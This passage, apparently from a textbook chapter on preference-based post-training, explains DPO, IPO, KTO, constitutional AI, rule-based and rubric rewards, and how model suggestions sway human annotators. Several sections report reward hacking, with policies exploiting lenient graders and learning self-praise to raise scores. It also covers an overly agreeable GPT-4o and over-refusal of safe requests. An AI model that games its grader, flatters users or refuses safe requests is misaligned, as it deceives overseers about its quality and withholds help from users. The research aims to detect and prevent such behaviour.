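Z(*x*) is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards. It therefore cancels out. With $y_c$ for the chosen reply and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

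$$L = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

The quantity *h* measures how much training has raised the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.693. Each gradient step pushes the chosen reply's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, just as reward-model training does with their scores. The push is scaled by β·σ(−β*h*).

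DPO is much simpler than policy-gradient training because the training program only has to compute the probabilities of existing replies. The reference model's probabilities never change, so the developer can compute them once in advance. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

DPO also sharpens split votes. With seven votes for B and three for A, the average loss is lowest when β*h* is 0.85. At β = 0.1, *h* is then 8.5, and an assistant that started with even odds between A and B again ends up writing B 99.98% of the time.

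### When both replies become less probable

The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' changes in log probability, so it can fall while the chosen reply becomes less probable. Suppose training halves the chosen reply's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a twentieth. Then *h* = log 0.5 − log 0.05 = 2.30. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.585. Researchers call this decline in the chosen reply's probability likelihood displacement, or preference displacement.

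The same freedom is harmless in a reward model, where adding 100 to every reply's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Here the numbers are the assistant's own probabilities, which must add up to 1. If the two replies each began with a probability of 0.2 and now have 0.1 and 0.01, the missing 0.29 has gone to replies that nobody compared. Some of these may be fine, but others may promise 45 days or refuse to discuss refunds.

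Lambert writes that training often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected reply. A likely cause is that the two replies have much in common. If both thank the customer and describe the same returns procedure, an update that makes the rejected reply less probable can easily make the chosen one less probable too. Lambert adds that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to behaviour outside the training data, and that nobody knows how much harm this does.

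One remedy adds a penalty to the loss for making the chosen reply less probable, such as λ times the fall in its log-probability. In the example, halving the reply's probability adds a penalty of 0.693λ and lowers the DPO loss by 0.108, so the total loss rises for any λ above 0.16. The developer then has to decide how strongly the model should imitate the chosen reply, which may be only the better of two poor ones.

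### IPO and KTO

DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry assumption that each reply has a score and that the gap between two scores determines how the votes split. Most datasets contain one vote per pair, so the recorded split is usually 100 to 0. The DPO loss then keeps falling as *h* grows, however large β is, just as a reward model's loss does on unanimous votes. The KL penalty can't restrain the policy as intended if the estimated reward has no limit.

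Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the assumption that votes reveal a score for each reply, as *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) notes. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that has a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1, the target for *h* is 5. If all ten annotators had chosen B, an assistant that started with even odds would end up writing B 99.3% of the time, and training would then stop. With the actual vote of seven to three, the average loss is lowest at *h* = 5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 2, so the assistant writes B 88% of the time instead of 99.98%. IPO therefore keeps more of the annotators' disagreement, but it doesn't prevent displacement, because its loss also depends only on the gap. In the example where both probabilities fell, the IPO loss still drops from 25 to 7.3.

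DPO and IPO both need pairs, whereas most products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) changes the assumption about what an answer means. It takes its name from the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which describes people as judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO treats a thumbs-up as a gain and a thumbs-down as a loss:

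$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} w_{+}\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta(\ell - z))\bigr) & \text{after a thumbs-up}\\[2pt] w_{-}\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta(z-\ell))\bigr) & \text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, and *z* is the reference point, an estimate of the policy's overall divergence from that model. The weights *w* let the developer balance thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, for example when thumbs-up are much more common. Both curves flatten far from the reference point, so a reply that the policy persistently gets wrong, perhaps because someone pressed the wrong button, gradually loses influence on training.

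However, KTO relies on every user having a similar standard for what counts as a good reply. A customer who dislikes the 30-day policy may give a thumbs-down to a correct statement of it, and with no second reply for comparison, the data doesn't show that the customer would have disliked a different answer too. Thumbs ratings also measure how users feel about a reply at the time. When OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025, it partly blamed a reward based on these ratings.

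### Fixed comparisons against new replies

DPO and policy-gradient training aim at the same solution. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that they work equally well under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model and policy that can represent exactly the same reward functions. There is even reason to expect the reward model to be a handicap, because it learns everything from the comparisons. It can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and it may lose some.

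In practice, methods that train on new replies from the policy usually perform better. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. To remove as many other differences as they could, they used the DPO loss for both routes, with the same starting model, comparisons and settings. The offline version trained on the comparisons directly. For the online version, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose the online version's summaries more often. The online method also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

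Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- Extra training wasn't the reason, because the online version still did better when both took the same number of gradient steps.
- A stronger pull towards the reference model wasn't enough to explain it, because both versions used the same one.
- Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely improved it, so it wasn't simply benefiting from more samples.
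- The improvement over offline DPO persisted when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so the reward model didn't need especially varied data.

The researchers favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and training then searches only among policies that do well by that rule. Offline DPO has to learn the harder skill of writing directly from the same data. In support of this explanation, reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did, and much smaller reward models selected summaries about as well as large ones. The researchers present it as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. It implies that the advantage of using a reward model over offline DPO should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

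In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) also credits much of the advantage of online training to the separate preference model. Zhang's method trains such a model and uses its probabilities as soft targets for offline training, so the policy doesn't have to generate new replies.

Online training depends on how well the labelling model judges the policy's new replies. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), replacing a dedicated reward model with a small language model fine-tuned to judge preferences made online DPO substantially worse, although the same judge worked well for labelling fixed data. The policy's new replies differed from those in the original data, and the judge had not adapted to them. Online training is also limited to the replies the policy writes. If the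 policy never writes the correct refund period, there is no correct reply for the reward model to score highly. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this limit in general terms.

The term "on-policy" can also be used loosely. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that most methods described this way collect replies in batches after each model update, and may mix in older data. Lambert reports that the makers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used no replies from their own models. They paired replies from a 32-billion-parameter model, as the chosen ones, with replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, as the rejected ones. This worked well enough to support the idea that a clear difference in quality within each pair matters more than which model wrote the replies.

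### Results that depend on scale and task

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest of the recent comparisons, with about 240 training runs, all on models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The training data were grade-school mathematics problems, and the models generated their own preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference model.

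| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online policy gradient (a form of GRPO) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, online training beat DPO by 8.9 points but took about six times as long as fine-tuning. At 0.5 billion, it was slightly behind DPO, perhaps because the smaller model rarely wrote a correct solution to learn from. SimPO went from worst to best as the models grew. Formatting explains part of that reversal, since another 3.9% of the fine-tuned 7-billion model's answers were correct but in the wrong format. On harder competition problems, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within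 0.54 points of each other.

Li also compared 20 versions of DPO, with five runs each, and found none significantly better than the original. Lambert mentions two of them, Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, as remedies for displacement. They scored 52.2 and 41.7, compared with 49.8 for plain DPO, and neither difference was significant after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. The data don't quite support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point, because the best version led by 4.1 points and five runs were too few to tell whether that lead was real. Li also used each version's published settings without tuning them. A safer conclusion is that nobody should expect a new loss to help without testing it on the model and task in question.

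These were problems with known answers, so the results may not carry over to human preferences. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) has the same limitation. It trained a policy to choose settings for systems of AI agents. On the same kind of mathematics problem, PPO reached 85.7%, GRPO 81.2% and DPO 79.8%. The gap between PPO and GRPO, both policy-gradient methods, was larger than the gap between GRPO and DPO. DPO also needed three times as many trial runs to produce its pairs.

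### Choosing between them

DPO is the better starting point for a developer with a fixed set of comparisons and a limited budget. Lambert recommends it for most practitioners and argues that the data and the initial model matter far more than the algorithm, although he accepts that policy-gradient methods perform slightly better in controlled comparisons. DPO also suits tasks where each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it to train an agent for long research tasks because online training would have cost too much. The agent attempted each task several times, and the training data, about 21,000 pairs, matched its two best attempts with its two worst.

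Policy-gradient training is worth using when the developer has a reward that stays reliable as the policy changes, and has the resources to keep checking it. Programs that test code or check mathematics often provide such a reward. A reward model fitted to human votes stays reliable until the policy starts writing replies unlike those the annotators saw. The developer then has to collect new comparisons or stop training.

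Best-of-*n* makes sense when there are few questions to answer or the developer can't change the model's parameters. It also takes little compute to test a reward model this way before training against it. If people like the highest-scoring of 16 replies less than one picked at random, the reward model has a flaw that policy-gradient training would probably exploit too.

The shop should correct its votes first, since either route would otherwise teach the assistant to promise 60 days. It could then run DPO on the corrected comparisons and read a sample of the assistant's new replies. If some promised 45 days, the shop could have annotators compare those with correct replies and run DPO again.

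## Turning written principles and rubrics into a reward

If the shop trains its assistant on votes, it has to collect new votes whenever its policy changes. It could instead list what a good refund reply must do and have a language model, called a grader or judge, check each new reply against the list. Training then uses the grader's verdicts as the reward. People read far fewer replies this way, but they still choose the criteria, decide how much each one counts and check that the grader applies them as intended.

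### Scoring the two refund replies

Suppose the shop writes three criteria. A reply earns 5 points for getting the refund policy right, 3 for stating a deadline and 1 for warmth. The grader marks each criterion $c_k$ as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Reply A meets the first two criteria and scores 8/9. Reply B gets the policy wrong but states a deadline and is warm, so it scores 4/9. This ranking reverses the annotators' vote. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, an assistant that initially wrote both replies equally often would learn to write A about 99% of the time.

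The rubric puts the reason for the preference into the reward. If the shop extends its refund period, it can edit a line of the rubric instead of collecting new votes. The rubric can also score replies that nobody has compared. For example, a warm reply with the right date would earn 9/9, more than either A or B.

The score still depends on easily overlooked details. B earns 3 points for stating a deadline even though the deadline is wrong. If the criterion said "gives the deadline as 30 days", B would score 1/9. A reply that meets all three criteria but puts the deadline after six paragraphs of shop history would still get full marks. The grader also needs the policy page. Without it, the grader might accept "60 days", as the seven annotators did, and B would beat A by 9/9 to 8/9.

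### Constitutional AI

An early version of this approach used general principles instead of a checklist. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without asking people to label harmful replies. They wrote 16 principles and started from a model trained only to be helpful:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply.
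2. It critiques its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites the answer. It repeats this step several times.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle.
5. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices and to human comparisons of helpfulness, then train the policy against it.

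Models supplied all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people supplied 135,296 for helpfulness. People also wrote about 42,000 of the harmful prompts.

The comparisons used soft labels. If the judging model gave option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, the target was 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. This worked much better than setting the target for the more likely option to 1. When the model reasoned before choosing, it gave its chosen option a probability of almost 1, so the researchers limited the targets to between 40% and 60%. Even these choices then produced only a small gap between the two scores.

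Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the researchers had told them to prefer replies that explained a refusal over evasive ones. The older human labels came from workers who hadn't received that instruction and had often rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new instruction rather than from replacing human labels.

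Too much training also made the assistant harsh or repetitive and led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Lambert reports that feedback from models has since become a default method in post-training.

### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves the grader to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, replaces such principles with narrow true-or-false statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply judges the user". Rules then specify which statements should be true of a reply, depending on whether the model should answer the request or refuse it.

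For each statement, the grader gives a probability $\phi_i$ that it is true. The total reward adds these probabilities, each with a weight, to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the grader's instructions. They then had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, including an ideal one and deliberately flawed ones, so the rules gave their correct order in advance. A small program chose the weights that best reproduced this order, using the loss

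$$L = \max\bigl(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\bigr)$$

If the helpfulness model scores a judgemental refusal 0.5 above a polite one, the loss starts at 1.5. It reaches zero once the rules shift the gap by 1.5 points in favour of the polite refusal.

This work compared rules with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. F1 combines the other two columns and is low if either is low.

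| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules kept the assistant from refusing too much, but the human comparisons made it safer. The rules' lead over helpfulness training alone was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The rules' benefit was clearer on unsafe requests from public chat logs, where a separate moderation model found no disallowed content in 74% of replies after helpfulness training alone, 96% with rules and 99% with human safety data.

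The first model trained on the human data refused every safe request in the test set, because only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example. The researchers fixed this by adding more refusals as bad examples. Rules don't depend on such examples, because the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy writes one.

Applying the rules required a capable grader, whose accuracy on the hand-labelled replies rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays, and suggest combining the rules with human comparisons for those tasks.

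### Rubrics for individual prompts

The three criteria for refunds wouldn't help grade an answer about chest pain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, therefore gave each prompt its own rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The researchers requested 7 to 20 items per question, and the models marked each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

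The researchers turned the items into a reward in two ways. One used the weighted formula above, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the reply a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked best overall, but makes it harder to see which criterion caused a low reward.

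A smaller experiment compared rubrics from different writers. It used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and held out 1,000 conversations for testing. All the rubric rows use the single-score method.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's 1–10 score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
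| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Expert knowledge improved the result, but model-written rubrics did about as well as physician-written ones when the model was given a good answer. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific rubrics in the main experiments.

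None of these alternatives was a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the results show that criteria help a grader, but not that rubrics work better than human comparisons. The main tests also used GPT-4o-mini to grade replies in both training and evaluation. Multiple-choice science questions were a more independent test because they had known answers. On those, the best rubric method did 7% better, in relative terms, than a grader scoring replies without a rubric.

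Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks of the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the answer is right.

### Replies that satisfy only the wording

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far rubric scores reflect better answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its replies. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same replies against the same rubrics.

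At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met. With the weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, graders accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion. For example, a grader might accept "bring the boots back" when the criterion requires the boots and the receipt. In the second, graders gave credit for something the reply only implied, and in the third, they accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

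The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. A second grader may therefore miss the same mistakes as the first. The panel consisted of language models too, so the figures wouldn't include mistakes that every model makes. Lambert also cites evidence that models prefer their own replies to those of other models, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own replies.

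In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bias to a grader to test whether a policy would learn it. They gave replies an extra 0.5 points for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of eight settings. Ordinary rubric training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, which would make the bias harder for a developer to notice.

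Developers can check a grader against human labels, but they have to decide whose labels to use. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CALICO*, had two trained experts apply the same written guide to messages people had sent to AI companions. The experts agreed on only 34.8% of the labels for intimacy. After the researchers tuned a model's instructions to one expert's labels, the model matched that expert on 75% of a small set of held-out messages and the other expert on 41%. Written criteria therefore don't settle disagreements about their meaning, and people may also change their criteria as they grade.

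### Missing criteria

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong grader, then asked the panel to compare its medical answers with those from before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

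The rubrics' content may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on things a reply should contain, and less than 9% was on avoiding faults or getting facts right. It is easier to list five facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench had a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on things to include, so having experts write the rubrics doesn't automatically solve the problem.

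### How much the weights matter

In the refund example, both replies state a deadline, so changing that criterion's weight can't change which reply wins. A wins as long as the weight for correct policy exceeds the weight for warmth. But if the shop replaces "warm" with six criteria worth 1 point each, such as thanking the customer, sympathising and closing politely, and B meets all six while A meets none, B wins by 9/14 to 8/14. The shop has counted warmth six times, even though no single criterion carries more weight than before.

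Experiments have given mixed results on how much careful weighting matters. Gunjal and colleagues got 38.8% on HealthBench without importance labels and 37.2% with them, while keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. In that test, having more criteria mattered more than labeling their importance. But when Mu and colleagues set their weights by hand, the assistant generally refused more safe requests than it did with fitted weights. Weights probably matter more when criteria conflict, as they do when a rule against unsafe answers encourages refusals.

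### Making rubrics harder to exploit

In the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions, but stronger graders cost more. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper remedy in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion counting every time. Within a step, they graded all replies to a prompt on the same criteria to keep the scores comparable.

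A stronger judge that had no part in training measured quality. On science questions, ordinary rubric training reached 67.5% and then declined, averaging 50.4% over the last third of the run. Dropping half the criteria raised that late average to 57.4%. On medical questions, the improvement was only about 2 points. Dropout barely changed the best score each run reached, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout, but this requires a reliable way to find the peak.

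Duplicated criteria make dropout less effective. If the shop drops each of its six warmth criteria with probability one half, it drops all six together in only one of every 64 steps on average. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the scores further.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without another grader. They have the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how probable those replies are without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric requires, this probability gets closer to the probability with the rubric. The measure followed the panel's scores closely and peaked within 100 training steps of their peak in every run.

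Developers can also change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor*, a 2026 method, repairs faults before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues describe other methods that revise rubrics during training by comparing replies, because a list written beforehand can miss habits the policy picks up later. If the shop's assistant began to bury the date in long replies, the shop could add "gives the refund period in the first two sentences". Some developers add criteria against known tricks, such as including favourable self-assessments in replies to impress the grader. These methods still depend on people or another model reading the replies to find each new trick.

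### How laboratories mix human and model feedback

Published training recipes say more about which kinds of feedback companies use than about how much of each. According to Lambert, Nvidia trained its recent models, including Nemotron Nano 3, on both human preferences collected by Scale AI and feedback from language models. Anthropic still uses constitutional AI and has updated its constitution. It has also experimented with principles written by outside groups. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models to refer to written safety policies.

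Early research often presented model feedback as an effective replacement for human feedback, but tested it mainly on chat. Later studies that included reasoning tasks favoured sending difficult cases to people and most of the rest to a model. Lambert knows of no study that has measured the best balance across a broader range of tasks. He recommends starting with model feedback and expects larger projects to add human data later.

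He also thinks developers rarely need to train their own grader, unless the task depends on a lot of private information. The shop could give an existing model its policy page and three criteria, then ask its refund staff to label a sample of replies. Where the staff and the grader disagree, the shop can check whether the grader misread the reply or the criterion was badly written. Staff could also reread some of the replies that got full marks, without looking at the rubric, to find faults that it omits and so doesn't penalize.

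## How the system changes what people report

When the shop's refund staff check the grader, they can mark each reply before seeing the grader's verdict, or read the verdict first and say whether they agree. If they read it first, their labels are partly a response to the grader they are supposed to be checking. Many annotation tools support this second approach. Yuan and colleagues list several, including Label Studio and Prodigy, in which a language model can fill in the labels for an expert to accept or edit.

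### Suggested answers

Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, tested a model's label suggestions on messages that experts had already labelled. They had 54 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sort 79 messages from phone customers into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints". Workers earned a two-cent bonus each time they matched the experts' label. Nineteen workers saw all 21 categories in alphabetical order. The others saw the five that the model rated most probable, with bars showing its confidence, and could click to see the rest. The model had a weak version, trained on 21 labelled messages, and a strong version, trained on 221.

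| Assistance | Model's accuracy | Workers' accuracy | Seconds per message | How often workers chose the model's top suggestion when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 9.36 | – |
| Weak model | 44% | 79% | 8.81 | 11% |
| Strong model | 59% | 78% | 9.07 | 26% |

Even the weak model helped, because its five suggestions included the right category 86% of the time. The time savings were small and disappeared when workers had to open the full list, which the assisted screens sorted by probability instead of alphabetically. Only the weak model's gain in accuracy was statistically significant.

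Desmond and colleagues concluded that the workers didn't rely too heavily on the model, but the last column gives some reason to doubt this. The strong model's top suggestion was wrong for 41% of messages, and workers chose it in 26% of those cases, so about 11% of all their labels repeated its mistakes. These made up roughly half of the workers' errors, compared with about 30% with the weak model. People would have made some of these mistakes anyway, and the messages that the strong model got wrong were probably harder. The researchers suggest that the difference may also have arisen because the weak model was often confidently wrong, which made workers more cautious.

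People who copy the same model make the same mistakes. A majority vote would keep those mistakes, and the Dawid-Skene method would treat the agreement as evidence that the answers are right.

People followed suggestions more closely on a task without agreed answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. For the New York quotes, which were about Covid vaccination, annotators chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested themes in a plain list, in a list labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes under each condition, and each person took part in only one condition.

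The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident. They failed about as many comprehension checks as the unassisted group, so they hadn't stopped reading.

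When annotators saw no suggestions, 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed for a quote were applied by a majority of them. When they saw the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of themes applied by all five annotators rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Telling people the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them.

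Majority voting can amplify the effect of a suggestion shown to every annotator. Suppose that, without the suggestion, each of five annotators independently applies a theme 45% of the time. A majority will then apply it 41% of the time. If the suggestion raises each annotator's rate to 70%, the majority's rate rises to 84%. Real themes vary in how easy they are to accept, but the example shows how a moderate effect on individuals can become a large effect on the training target.

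The new labels also made the models look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people working unassisted and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions. A developer who trained a new model on such labels would partly teach it to imitate the old one, and the new model would score well on a test set made in the same way.

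They would also change what a researcher concluded about the community. Without suggestions, annotators found only four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, but they found 19 when they could see GPT-4's list.

Schroeder and colleagues can't say which count is right. Unassisted annotators agreed with each other only modestly, so their majority isn't a reliable standard, and the model may sometimes have pointed out a theme they had missed. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with people, which may mean that the models applied some themes differently than people did. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score was 0.20 against unassisted labels and 0.76 against assisted ones, so the assisted annotators seem to have applied the theme as the model did. This would also raise agreement between annotators, and a developer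 who used agreement to measure quality would take it for an improvement.

The annotators were crowdworkers with no connection to the communities, and the researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous task. Experts might resist suggestions more, and newer models might make better ones. Better suggestions may bring a different risk, since people in Desmond and colleagues' study accepted more of the strong model's mistakes.

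The shop can use suggestions for tasks such as sorting messages by product, where staff can check the answer. To measure the grader's accuracy, the shop needs staff to label at least a sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts.

### Criteria that change during labelling

People can also change their minds about what a label means because of the examples they have already labelled. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. Someone labelling web pages as "about travel" may start with hotels and airlines, then come across a blog post about a daily commute and have to decide whether "travel" includes commuting. The pages they labelled earlier keep their old labels unless they go back and change them.

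In *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average. That is about 37 changed labels per expert. Carelessness alone could cause many changes, but it should move pages into and out of a category about equally often. If someone moved 28 pages into a category and 9 out of it, the category had probably become broader for them. This kind of imbalance was statistically significant for six of the nine experts.

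*Consistency is Key* found that annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about a quarter of the time. If their criteria had changed between labels, some of those contradictions were not random noise.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort items into named groups within each label. Someone deciding whether pictures show a cat could put lions in one group and cat posters in another, and later move a whole group from "cat" to "not cat". Amershi reports that people using this tool revised their labels more and labelled more consistently than people using an ordinary labelling tool. The groups also record decisions that a plain yes or no would leave out.

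Desmond and colleagues suggest that a model's recommendations might also help, because the model learns from a person's earlier labels and its recommendations can remind them how they labeled similar items. That would make the labels more consistent, but the person might have had a good reason to label an item differently.

Written criteria change in the same way. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic graders. The practitioners had to check a language model's lists of the people, companies and other entities named in 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the practitioners could edit, and then wrote several possible checks for each one, some as code and some as instructions to a language model. Meanwhile, the practitioners gave individual outputs a thumbs-up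 or thumbs-down, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched those grades.

Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners, who could either choose criteria first or grade a few of a model's outputs first. Either way, the study found that people needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out their criteria by grading. One participant said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers call the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, had a rule that every entity in a list must be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns.

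These changes can be improvements or concessions. Someone who adds a rule after finding a new fault has learned something about the task. Someone who relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it may have realised that the rule was too strict, or may have become used to poor work, and the grades look the same either way. To stay consistent with earlier grades, another participant gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, which made the record of their opinion less accurate.

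The study was small and used an assigned task, and Shankar and colleagues didn't measure how many grades the drift affected. Drift is still a problem for rubric-based training, because a developer usually fixes the rubric before the policy has produced most of the replies that will be graded with it. The researchers point out that any change to the model can prompt people to revise their criteria again. They recommend that people refine the criteria while grading outputs, and two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful. The shop could have its staff grade 20 replies, revise the rubric, and grade the same 20 again before using the rubric in training.

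### Feedback that depends on what the learner usually does

An annotator's marks can change because the system has improved, even if the annotator's criteria stay the same. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

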